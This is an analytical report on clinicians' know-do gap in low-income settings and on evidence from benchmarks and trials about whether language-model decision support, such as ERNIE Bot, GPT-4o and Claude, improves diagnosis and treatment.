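Daniels and colleagues also report that researchers in Delhi and China later gave the same clinicians a tuberculosis vignette. The clinicians recommended the right tests more often than they had for the actors, by 62 percentage points in Delhi and 47 in China.

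*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) found an equally large gap for one illness and almost none for another in the Indian state of Bihar. The study's 340 clinicians, 80% of whom had no medical degree, all answered vignettes on childhood diarrhoea and pneumonia. An actor playing the father of a two-year-old also visited each clinic, describing diarrhoea in 178 clinics and pneumonia in 162. The correct treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and widely available. Meng and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in Sichuan.

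| Place and illness | What the clinician did | In the vignette | With the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, diarrhoea | Gave rehydration salts | 72% | 17% |
| Bihar, diarrhoea | Gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 21% | 72% |
| Bihar, pneumonia | Gave the right drugs and no harmful ones | 9% | 13% |
| Sichuan, diabetes | Diagnosed diabetes | 95% | 80% |
| Sichuan, diabetes | Specified type 2 diabetes | 30% | 4% |
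| Sichuan, angina | Diagnosed angina | 17% | 20% |

The visits for diarrhoea lasted 1.6 minutes on average, and 93% of clinicians prescribed something for a child they hadn't seen. The child's absence might explain why some gave no treatment, but can't explain the harmful drugs. Clinicians did about as badly on pneumonia in the vignette as in practice. The true rate of correct care for pneumonia was probably lower than 13%, since the child needed to go to hospital and Mohanan and colleagues had no data on referrals.

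Some errors that looked like carelessness were partly due to ignorance. In the diarrhoea vignette, 36 clinicians who had prescribed antibiotics then told the interviewer they hadn't. They may not have known which of their drugs were antibiotics, and software could easily supply that information.

In Sichuan, the share of clinicians who diagnosed type 2 diabetes fell from 30% in the vignette to 4% with the actor. This may exaggerate the problem, because most clinicians recognised diabetes and some may not have bothered to tell the patient which type it was. The prescribing results are more worrying. Among clinicians who prescribed any drugs, 95% chose a correct one in the vignette and 52% did so for the actor. The interviews also took place a month before the visits, so the clinicians had in effect rehearsed the case.

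Clinicians knew how to handle diarrhoea in Bihar and diabetes in Sichuan but didn't do it, and they knew little about pneumonia in Bihar or angina in Sichuan. A tool that supplies knowledge can therefore help more with pneumonia and angina, which are also more likely to kill the patient quickly.

### How much of the shortfall is missing knowledge

Hammer, Das and Mohpal (2016), in *The "Know-Do" gap in primary medical care*, matched each visit in rural Madhya Pradesh with the same clinician's vignette. The cases were angina, asthma and a child's diarrhoea. These are their counts for 366 visits to doctors with an MBBS:

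| Treatment in the vignette | Actor got the right treatment only | Actor got the right treatment plus unnecessary drugs | Actor got the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment only | 25 | 46 | 44 |
| Right treatment plus unnecessary drugs | 42 | 114 | 81 |
| Wrong treatment | 1 | 8 | 5 |

The qualified doctors gave the wrong treatment in 130 visits (35.5%). In 125 of those, the same doctor had included the right treatment in the vignette, and in the other five (about 4%) the doctor had got the vignette wrong too. Clinicians without an MBBS treated 47.6% of the actors wrongly, and in about a third of those visits (16% of all their visits) they had also been wrong in the vignette. By this measure, missing knowledge explains almost none of the qualified doctors' failures and about a third of the other clinicians' failures.

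Missing knowledge seems to explain more of the failures if unnecessary drugs also count as a failure. The MBBS doctors then fell short in 298 visits, and in 208 of them (70%) they had also given unnecessary or wrong treatment in the vignette. For the other clinicians the share is about 62%. Hammer and colleagues call clinicians who over-treated in both the vignette and the visit "misinformed", and ask how qualified doctors could think that antibiotics are good for asthma. Some of them may have known better and described their usual prescription in the vignette. Still, missing knowledge looks like a large part of the problem of needless antibiotics, but a small part, at least for qualified doctors, of the failure to give a man with angina aspirin or a referral.

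Vignettes are also a noisy measure of knowledge. When Banerjee and colleagues compared clinicians' answers to the same vignettes months apart, the correlation was only about 0.3. Lucky guesses count as knowledge, which makes the know-do gap look wider than it is. Before correction for this, clinicians in Madhya Pradesh who got the vignette right were 14 percentage points more likely to treat the test patient correctly than those who got it wrong. Banerjee and colleagues corrected the estimates in several ways, and the highest result at any of the four sites with suitable data was 42 points. Knowing the right treatment therefore raises the chance of giving it by less than half as much as it would if clinicians always used their knowledge.

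In a more recent analysis of African data, the know-do gap also explains most of the failures to give recommended treatment. Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, linked 2,212 visits by sick children in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria to the treating clinicians' answers to vignettes. In the vignette, 77% of clinicians recommended rehydration fluids, but only 51% of children diagnosed with dehydration got them. Missing knowledge explained between 0% and 40% of the failures to give recommended treatment, depending on the country and the illness.

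The zero is for pneumonia in Burundi, where 19 of 20 children got antibiotics, so it rests on the one child who did not. A bigger weakness is that Clarke-Deelder and colleagues took each clinician's diagnosis as correct and checked only whether the treatment matched it. A child with pneumonia whom the clinician diagnosed and treated for malaria would count as correctly treated. The analysis therefore leaves out misdiagnoses, which a diagnostic tool is supposed to prevent, and probably understates the role of missing knowledge. In the Congolese vignettes, interviewers also read out a list of possible treatments, which made it easier to pick the right one.

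### Why clinicians do less than they know

Lack of time can't explain much of the shortfall in care at clinics with few patients, though it may still matter in crowded hospital outpatient departments. Banerjee and colleagues had observers sit in clinics for a whole day in two Indian samples. Clinicians spent about 15 minutes a day with patients in Madhya Pradesh and about 30 minutes in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, although they were in their clinics for four to six hours. Village clinicians in the national survey had reported far more, two and a half hours a day. Banerjee and colleagues also cite World Bank surveys in which the average primary health centre in Nigeria saw one patient a day.

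Clinicians may also lack a reason to make the effort. In *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2015) sent actors posing as patients to public and private clinicians in rural Madhya Pradesh, including doctors who worked in both sectors. According to Banerjee and colleagues, those doctors treated 37.3% of cases correctly in their public clinics, where they earned a salary, and 56.6% in their private ones, where they earned fees. Because the doctors were the same, missing knowledge can't explain the 19-point difference.

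Even in private practice, these doctors fell about 40% short of what they knew. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that poor pay explains this gap, because patients paid more for longer visits. Ten extra minutes with a patient was associated with about $0.80 more revenue, or $4.80 an hour, in an area where workers with similar schooling earned about $7.30 a day. The researchers calculate that clinicians could have raised their income by 30–50% by spending another half hour a day with the patients they already had. The link between visit length and revenue is a correlation, so some patients may have been willing to pay more for everything. But the pattern was nearly the same across different patients of the same clinician.

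Their own explanation is that patients distrust doctors. They quote a gynaecologist in Patna who said that if she asked for tests costing 10,000 rupees straight away, the patient would "run away and not come back", so she gave some medicine first and brought up the tests later. In their model, patients can't tell a knowledgeable clinician from an ignorant one, and they suspect that expensive advice is a way to make money. A knowledgeable clinician who recommends the right test on the first visit may lose the patient, so he offers the same cheap remedy an ignorant one would. If the model is right, anything that convinces patients of a clinician's quality should improve care, even if the clinician learns nothing new.

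It is unclear how far this applies outside India. In Senegal, *Measuring patient trust* (Kovacs, 2019) found that patients generally trusted their healthcare providers, and where that is true there is less for the model to explain.

An experiment in Bihar and the southern state of Karnataka gives more direct evidence that clinicians respond to what they think patients want. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, varied what actors asked for, whether clinics had rehydration salts in stock, and whether clinicians profited from selling medicines. Clinicians prescribed the salts 27 percentage points more often when the actor said he wanted them. A reliable supply raised prescribing by about 7 points. Removing the profit from drug sales made no difference on average but raised prescribing by 9 points at pharmacies.

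Wagner and colleagues estimate that 42% of the failure to prescribe rehydration salts came from clinicians' belief that patients didn't want them. Another 6% came from the salts being out of stock and 5% from financial incentives, which leaves almost half unexplained. The belief was largely mistaken, since most caregivers in the accompanying survey preferred the salts, as Clarke-Deelder and colleagues report in their discussion of the experiment. So some of the gap between what clinicians know and what they do comes from not knowing what patients want, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

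### What a training course changed

Das, Chowdhury and colleagues ran a randomized trial of teaching, the most direct remedy for missing knowledge. The Liver Foundation, a public health organisation in West Bengal, offered informal providers a free nine-month course of 72 sessions, totalling 150 hours, on topics from basic anatomy to avoiding harmful practices. A lottery gave places to half of the 304 providers who wanted to join, and the other half had to wait until the study was over. Starting three months or more after the course ended, actors visited both groups and described symptoms of angina, asthma or a child's diarrhoea. The actors didn't know who had taken the course, and the trainers hadn't known which illnesses the researchers would use.

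The trained group handled 59.8% of cases correctly, compared with 52.0% in the other group. The estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 15.5, so the true effect could be very small. Average attendance was only 56%. Das and colleagues estimate that attending every session would produce a gain of 13.3 points, which would bring an informal provider to about the level of the local public doctors. Those doctors handled 67% of cases correctly, though this figure comes from only 33 visits. The course cost about $175 per person.

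The course did not reduce unnecessary treatment. About 70% of actors got an unnecessary or harmful medicine in both groups, and the share who got the right treatment and nothing else barely differed (12.4% against 10.9%). Banerjee, who worked on the trial, told Asian Scientist (*Training Informal Healthcare Providers In India*) that patients tend to feel cheated if they leave without drugs, and that providers earn money by selling them.

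Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues later analysed the vignettes that the same providers had answered before and after the course, and found almost no gain in knowledge. Trained providers asked slightly more of the recommended questions in the vignettes but were no better at choosing the right treatment. The improvement with actors came mostly from providers who had already known the right treatment before the course, rather than from new knowledge. In the trained group, these providers were about 19 percentage points more likely to treat an actor correctly than those who had not known it, while in the untrained group knowing the treatment made almost no difference.

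Banerjee and colleagues read this as support for their model, with the course signalling quality. Many patients knew that their provider was attending it, because he closed his clinic for classes, and they admired the organisation running it. But the actors followed the same script with every provider and didn't know who had taken the course, so their own trust can't explain the difference. The trained providers must have changed how they treated patients in general. They may have expected more trust from patients, as the model implies, but the course may also have reminded them of things they knew or made them take more pride in their work. Nobody measured what patients believed, so the trial can't show which explanation is right.

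### Reminders as well as knowledge

If a course that taught almost nothing new could improve care, a tool might also help clinicians who already know the answer. An on-screen alert can remind a clinician of a skipped step when it matters. Some failures look well suited to this. In Nigeria, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues found that only 8 of 30 children whom clinicians had diagnosed with dehydration got rehydration fluids. Once the diagnosis was entered, even a program without a language model could have prompted the clinician about fluids.

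Software that asks its own questions, as the old expert systems did, might also help, since clinicians in Bihar asked the father of the child with diarrhoea only 2.7 of the 12 essential questions on average. A tool could also tell clinicians that most parents are happy to get rehydration salts. It might reduce patients' distrust too, since a clinician could show the patient that an independent source also recommends the test. But a suspicious patient may trust the software no more than the doctor, and none of these studies tested this.

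A reminder only works if the clinician opens the tool and enters the patient's details, and someone who spends 1.6 minutes on a visit may not do either. Reminders also can't change how clinicians earn money, and in West Bengal even 150 hours of teaching did not change the sale of unnecessary drugs. Mohanan and colleagues recommend better monitoring and incentives alongside training, and a tool that records each visit could help supervisors monitor clinicians. Those records would need checking against real visits, because a clinician could enter questions he knew he should ask but didn't.

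The know-do gap also limits what we can learn about a tool from an experiment with written cases. Suppose a tool raises clinicians' scores on such cases by 20 points. If its advice carries over to patients no better than the clinicians' own knowledge does, then even the highest estimate from Banerjee and colleagues, 42%, implies a gain of only about eight points in the clinic. The gain could be larger if the tool is open during the visit and prompts the clinician to act, or close to zero if the clinician doesn't use it.

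## How language models score on cases from poorer settings

The argument for decision support also depends on the tool giving correct answers for patients in under-resourced areas. The study most like the unannounced clinic visits was done in China, where actors playing patients consulted chatbots.

### Test patients for chatbots

Si and colleagues trained two actors to present asthma and unstable angina, the more dangerous form of angina. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the actors described their symptoms to the free version of ERNIE Bot 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and answered its questions. They presented each illness three times for every combination of six patient traits, such as sex, age and household wealth, for a total of 384 consultations. In February 2025, the team repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care clinicians in Luohe, a mid-sized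 city in Henan province, with 40 consultations for each.

| | Clinicians | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 40 | 384 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere in the answer | 25% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 25% | 55.5% | 75% | 90% |
| At least one correct drug | 10% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
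| At least one inappropriate or harmful drug | 20% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Drugs per consultation | 0.65 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The chatbots' lead in diagnosis is too large to be explained by small samples, since the 95% confidence interval for the clinicians is 11% to 39%. But the marking helped the chatbots, because a diagnosis counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the answer, and chatbots tend to list several. If only the first diagnosis counts, ERNIE Bot's lead over the clinicians shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 30. All of the clinicians' correct diagnoses were of angina, which they recognised in 56% of visits, and none were of asthma.

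The drug comparison is less fair to the clinicians. They prescribed so few drugs that many must have prescribed none, and prescribing none counted as a failure. Yet sending a man with unstable angina straight to hospital is reasonable, and the researchers' list of correct treatments for angina includes referral. The know-do gap probably lowered the clinicians' scores too.

The chatbots did much worse on unnecessary care. Between 44% and 50% of the tests they asked for were unnecessary, against 15% of the clinicians'. The share of inappropriate drugs was similar, at 16–25% for the chatbots and 18% for the clinicians, but a similar share of five or six drugs still leaves the patient with more unsuitable ones than a similar share of one. Si and colleagues point out that a chatbot which suggests more of everything will suggest more bad things too, but they describe the proportion of unnecessary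 tests and drugs as similar to the clinicians', which their figures support only for drugs.

Some of the over-prescribing comes from counting suggestions as prescriptions. When a chatbot lists salbutamol and terbutaline, it is giving two examples of one kind of drug, and a good clinician would pick one. A clinician who can't tell which suggestions matter would find the list harder to use.

In one published transcript, ERNIE Bot told an actor playing a non-smoker with asthma symptoms that he probably had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease more typical of smokers, partly because he lived in the countryside. It then suggested drugs that open the airways, which are also right for asthma, so the prescription would count as correct despite the wrong diagnosis. It also suggested ibuprofen, which can set off attacks in some people with asthma. The actor contributed to the error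 by saying he had no allergies, although his script gave him allergic rhinitis, a useful clue to asthma. Real patients make the same kind of mistake.

ERNIE Bot also recommended more drugs and tests to wealthier patients. It suggested an average of 4.45 drugs and 3.26 tests to actors who said their household was well off, compared with 3.73 drugs and 2.93 tests to those who said it was poor. It was no better at diagnosing the wealthier patients. The chatbot seems to have offered them more than they needed, though sparing poor patients an expense could be sensible. Sex and rural residence made no difference.

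ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 diagnosed better than the older ERNIE Bot but ordered unnecessary tests at least as often. Better design may prevent this. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, a randomized trial across 11 Chinese provinces, a chatbot that researchers developed with local communities scored 4.27 for appropriate test ordering, against 2.68 for usual care. That trial and Si and colleagues' study measured over-testing in different ways, so the contrast shows only that chatbots needn't be worse than clinicians at avoiding unnecessary tests.

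### Questions from Kenyan nurses and Rwandan health workers

Two diseases cover little of the range of problems in a clinic. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) draws on 7,606 scenarios that 145 Kenyan nurses wrote based on the patients they see. The researchers asked 51 medical graduates to answer them as if advising a nurse, and compared the answers to 507 of the scenarios with those of five models. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, which the researchers say is typical of those who supervise nurses in public clinics.

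Six Kenyan family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria without knowing who or what had written them. These are some of the average scores:

| | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
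| Including nothing unnecessary | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

OpenAI's o3 did best on most criteria. The judges scored it higher than the doctors (4.86 against 4.33) for taking account of region, culture and resources, which is surprising because critics expect models to be weakest there. The researchers had told the models to answer as a professor of primary care in Kenya and to use local guidelines, so a clinician who asks a question without such instructions may get less suitable advice.

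Rutunda and colleagues ran a similar test in Rwanda, where 101 community health workers recorded spoken questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about cases like those they met at work. After nurses removed the unclear ones, 5,609 remained, and malaria was the most common named topic. General practitioners, senior nurses and five models answered them, and senior doctors scored a sample of 506. Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Gemini beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and it scored higher on its weakest topic (4.32) than the general practitioners or the nurses did on their best. A model's answer in English cost about a third of a US cent, while a general practitioner's cost $5.43, although the researchers think they paid above the usual rate.

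Rutunda and colleagues suspect that their evaluators preferred the models' full, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones. In both countries, the clinicians did relatively well at leaving out irrelevant material and badly at including everything important, as one would expect of brief answers. A health worker treating a sick child may prefer a brief answer if it includes the crucial step. The evaluators may also have been able to tell from the style which answers came from a model.

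But brevity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Kenyan judges thought the doctors' advice was more likely to cause harm and that the harm would be more severe. Mwaniki and colleagues had also removed 231 poor or incomplete answers from doctors before the comparison, which made the doctors look better than they were.

The two studies agree closely, but they aren't independent. They have six authors in common and use much the same scoring criteria, which both teams adapted from Google's work on medical models. Neither study followed up any patients.

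### Fever in Nigeria

*IyàwóBench* is harder for the models because each case has one correct answer. It contains 200 artificial fever cases generated from summary statistics on 1,200 patients at 19 health centres in Oyo State. The model must choose whether to send the patient to hospital within the hour, refer them the same day or treat them at the health centre. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 67.5% of cases. Three of Meta's Llama models scored 59.5%, 43% and 39%.

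No model recommended that an emergency patient stay at the health centre, and the developers report this as a safety score of 100%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that answered "refer now" every time would also score 100% on safety. Half of the cases were emergencies, so that program would be 50% accurate, which is better than two of the Llama models. Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B also got perfect safety scores, even though the scoring program could hardly ever find a decision in their answers because they did not follow the required format. This gave them near-zero accuracy, but their medical reasoning looked sensible when the developers read a sample of it.

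A family referred unnecessarily may have to pay for transport to a distant hospital. A tool that refers nearly everyone is also no use to a health centre, which could already do that without it.

Every model received the same instructions, so the experiment can't support the developers' conclusion that systems with built-in World Health Organization guidelines beat general models by up to 28.5 points. One author set the correct answers without a panel of doctors to check them, and he also owns a clinical tool that runs on Claude Sonnet. With those caveats, two-thirds correct is much less flattering than the 4.5 out of 5 from Rwanda, and it concerns a decision health workers face every day.

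### Why a model can do worse in a poorer place

The most basic reason is that the same symptoms point to different diseases in different places. In an invented example, fever with headache occurs in 60% of malaria patients and 40% of influenza patients. At a clinic where 40 of every 100 feverish patients have malaria and 10 have influenza, a patient with those symptoms is six times as likely to have malaria (40 × 0.6 against 10 × 0.4). At a clinic where one has malaria and 40 have influenza, influenza is about 27 times as likely. A model trained mostly on texts from rich countries can therefore describe both diseases accurately and still misjudge which is more likely.

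Local knowledge also includes which treatments and tests a clinic can provide. Mwaniki and colleagues give the example of a drug that is right in principle but that a rural clinic doesn't stock. ERNIE Bot tends to request three tests, which is a similar problem for a clinic without a laboratory. National guidelines also differ, so an answer that correctly follows American practice can conflict with local guidelines.

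Researchers have started to build tests around these differences. AfriMed-QA is a large set of African medical examination questions in English, and Rutunda and colleagues report that models performed differently on it than on the American licensing exam. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on Kenya's guidelines for dispensaries and health centres. Examination questions are an easy way to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but they usually include the correct answer among the options, and a doctor seeing a patient has no such list.

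Four of the models that Rutunda and colleagues tested scored only 0.15 points lower on average when questioned in Kinyarwanda, and they still beat the clinicians. The fifth model, Meditron-70B, gave unusable answers. The questions were cleaner than they would be in a clinic, because linguists had corrected every transcript of the recordings. The linguists also had to edit most of the early machine translations into English, leaving only 586 of the first 2,784 unchanged. After the team switched to GPT-4o, 2,711 of the remaining 2,825 needed no changes.

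Models can still misread local shorthand. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that a tool's advice in a Kenyan clinic network matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. Its rare hallucinations were mostly misread acronyms or drug names.

A clinic without a reliable internet connection can't use the strongest models, because they run on the companies' servers. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, shrank a small Chinese model to fit on an ordinary laptop in Uganda and trained it further on 50 conditions common in East Africa. Its first diagnosis was right in 8 of 10 cases, but that is a very small sample, and the researchers drew the cases from the same templates as the training material, so they were similar to the questions it was trained on. Each step also takes the laptop 40–60 seconds, in a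 district where, they say, one clinical officer may see 80–120 patients a day. In *IyàwóBench*, the smallest Llama model, which is about the size that could run on a local machine, scored 39%.

### Cases with something missing

Nearly all of these tests give the model a complete, tidy case. The Kenyan doctors and the Rwandan nurses both discarded incomplete scenarios. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that complete cases hide the most dangerous failures. In one test they cite, researchers cut the information in 1,000 simulated headache consultations from a full history to a fifth of that. The share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get longer. In another test, almost no model noticed when missing information had made a question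 unanswerable, and the models answered with full confidence.

False information also makes language models less accurate. In one set of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% after researchers added a plausible falsehood. A clinician who writes "malaria" in the notes of a child with pneumonia may mislead a model in much the same way.

Sivanathan and colleagues say they are mainly worried about patients who use chatbots alone, not about aids for clinicians. But the weakest clinicians collect the least information, as the vignette surveys showed, so a model helping them would often get incomplete information. These results suggest that it would often give a confident answer anyway. It could ask for what is missing, though some models do this better than others. In the Chinese study, DeepSeek R1 covered 65% of the essential questions and tests, against 37% for the clinicians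 and 20% for ERNIE Bot.

### Newer models and specialised tools

Local tests take so long to run and publish that the models are out of date when the results appear. The Rwandan study used GPT-4o, the Kenyan researchers collected the models' answers in mid-2025, and even the Nigerian benchmark included nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. By June 2026, other researchers were testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For medical knowledge, the local scores therefore probably understate what a clinician could get from a model today.

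Tests on other cases give some idea of how quickly models are improving. *JAMA Network Open* published a comparison of 21 models on 29 cases, and HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports overall scores from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for the much newer Grok 4. The models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities early on, which makes them less useful to clinicians who need help deciding what to look for. *LiveClin* (2026) compared models with hospital doctors of different Chinese-style grades on 100 cases. Only GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better than attending physicians, and no model matched the more senior chief physicians. *LiveClin* argues that general upgrades no longer automatically improve clinical reasoning, but several generations of models have come out since GPT-5, so its results are poor evidence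 about the current ones.

A health ministry also has to choose between a general chatbot and a product made for doctors. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, compared the two. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, including on 100 questions from practising physicians, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On those questions the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search, according to the abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in 2026. If that result holds up, a clinician who can search Google on a phone already has something close to a specialised product.

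The *Nature Medicine* paper's finding that general models outperform specialised clinical tools may not hold up. One of the journal's reviewers wrote that the paper's first version had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, but accepted that general models probably do score highly on standard tests. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) then found the opposite, with practising American doctors rating OpenEvidence more accurate, more useful and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Its questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, whereas those in the *Nature Medicine* paper came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, so each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users.

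The African studies are more relevant, and in them specialised models did not score better than general ones. Meditron-70B, which was built for medicine, came last of the five models in Rwanda. In Kenya, Google's medical model MedGemma scored about as well as the general ones, with the practical advantage that a health system can run it on its own computers.

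## Experiments that gave doctors a search engine or a language model

A model that answers well on its own may still be of little use to a doctor who can't ask it a sensible question or recognise a good answer. Researchers have studied how well doctors do with search engines and with language models.

### Search engines

Tang (2006), in *Googling for a diagnosis*, tested Google on 26 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the year before. Tang and a colleague, both hospital doctors in Brisbane, read each case without looking at the answer and typed in three to five search terms. They noted up to three diagnoses that stood out in the results and seemed to fit. One of these was right in 15 cases (58%, 95% confidence interval 38% to 77%).

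The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many cases the two doctors would have solved without Google. Tang admits that some diagnoses were already evident to them, which could have affected their search terms. They looked for unusual phrases, such as "cardiac arrest sleep", and thought that searching would work better for diseases with distinctive signs than for those with vague symptoms.

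Medical students are probably closer than Tang to a clinician with limited knowledge. *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* reports a test of 48 students in Japan, who got 63.6% of diagnoses right without Google and 76.2% with it. Their confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Some of the gain may have come from attempting the same cases twice.

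Yang and colleagues' study of 67 hard cases allows a comparison between search and a language model. Their main measure was coverage, the share of answers in which at least one suggested diagnosis was right or close enough to lead to the right one. They also recorded how often a doctor's or model's top-ranked diagnosis was correct.

| | Answers | Coverage | Most likely diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
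| Gastroenterologists without help | 786 | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| Gastroenterologists with any help | 402 | 45.5% | 37.8% |
| Of these, search engine only | 87 | 51.7% | 42.5% |
| Of these, literature database only | 138 | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 268 | 76.1% | 48.9% |

The doctors chose when and where to look things up, so the table doesn't show that searching doubled their coverage. More diligent doctors may have searched more, or doctors may have searched only when they already had a promising idea. Coverage was only 34.4% when they used two kinds of help, probably because they kept looking when they were stuck.

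Claude's advantage over the doctors is also smaller than the coverage figures suggest. Claude listed 5.6 possible diagnoses per case and the doctors 1.4, which gave Claude more chances to include the right one. Its lead over doctors who had help was 31 percentage points on coverage but 11 on the most likely diagnosis. No doctor in the study used a language model, so the study can't show how many of Claude's good suggestions a doctor would have accepted.

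The study doesn't test doctors in less developed areas either. All the participants worked in tertiary hospitals, the top level of the Chinese system. Even so, when five of these specialists reviewed 224 of their own errors, they attributed 64% to missing knowledge, and the share was higher for diseases outside their specialty. Yang and colleagues warn that uneven access to the best models could worsen regional inequality.

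McDuff and colleagues compared doctors using a language model, doctors using ordinary search and doctors using neither. The doctors with the model were the most accurate, according to a summary in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*.

### A trial in the United States and one in Pakistan

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave 25 American doctors access to GPT-4, while another 25 had only their usual resources, such as Google and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training.

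For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who didn't know which group the doctor was in gave each diagnosis one point if it was plausible, up to two for the findings in its favour and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis and the next steps were worth up to two points each. That makes 19 points if the next steps share a single mark. Only two of them depend on the final diagnosis, so a doctor could name the wrong disease and still score well by reasoning carefully about the findings.

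Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Doctors with access to GPT-4 did hardly better than doctors without it, although the model itself scored 92%. One possible explanation is that the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, while 29 of the 50 doctors had never used such a model or did so less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest that better instructions would help. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up trial, prompted by this result, that used a version of GPT-4 set up to work through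 the diagnosis with the clinician.

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at LUMS found a much larger benefit in a similar trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 60 participants were licensed Pakistani physicians with training in the use of language models, and 58 finished the trial. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, sets a minimum of ten hours of training, including practice in writing instructions for the models and judging their answers. According to LUMS, the participants completed 20 hours.

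One group could use GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The other could use PubMed (a database of medical research), Google without its AI summaries, and anything else except language models. Both groups had 75 minutes for up to six cases. The scoring rules registered in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) are the same as those in the American trial.

The doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case (604 seconds with GPT-4o and 635 without). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which puts its score at about 83%.

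The doctors beat the model in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of these wins are bound to be luck, since doctors' scores vary from case to case, but it would be useful if doctors could tell which cases they handle better than the model.

Training doctors to use AI may be essential, as Qazi's team concludes, but the trial didn't test this because both groups had the training. It measured only the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors. Doctors without training might have gained just as much.

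### Whether weaker doctors gain more

The American doctors scored 74% with their usual resources and gained 2 points from a language model. The Pakistani doctors scored 43% and gained about 28 points. The trials differed in many other ways, so this comparison is not enough to show that weaker doctors gain more. If they do, that would strongly support the argument that decision support can help in under-resourced areas.

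| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Training in using the model | Not required | About 20 hours |
| Doctors | 26 senior doctors and 24 trainees, recruited through three university centres | 58 licensed doctors from several institutions |
| Comparison group's resources | UpToDate, Google and whatever else they normally used | PubMed, Google without AI summaries and whatever else they wanted |
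| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score reported | Median | Mean |
| Model's score alone | 92% | About 83% |

The two trials seem to have had different standards, because GPT-4o scored about nine points lower than GPT-4 even though it is newer and unlikely to be worse at diagnosis. The Pakistani cases may have been harder or the graders stricter. The Pakistani trial also reported means instead of medians, which could explain some of the difference because a few very poor answers lower a mean more. So part of the 31-point difference between the two comparison groups may have nothing to do with the doctors.

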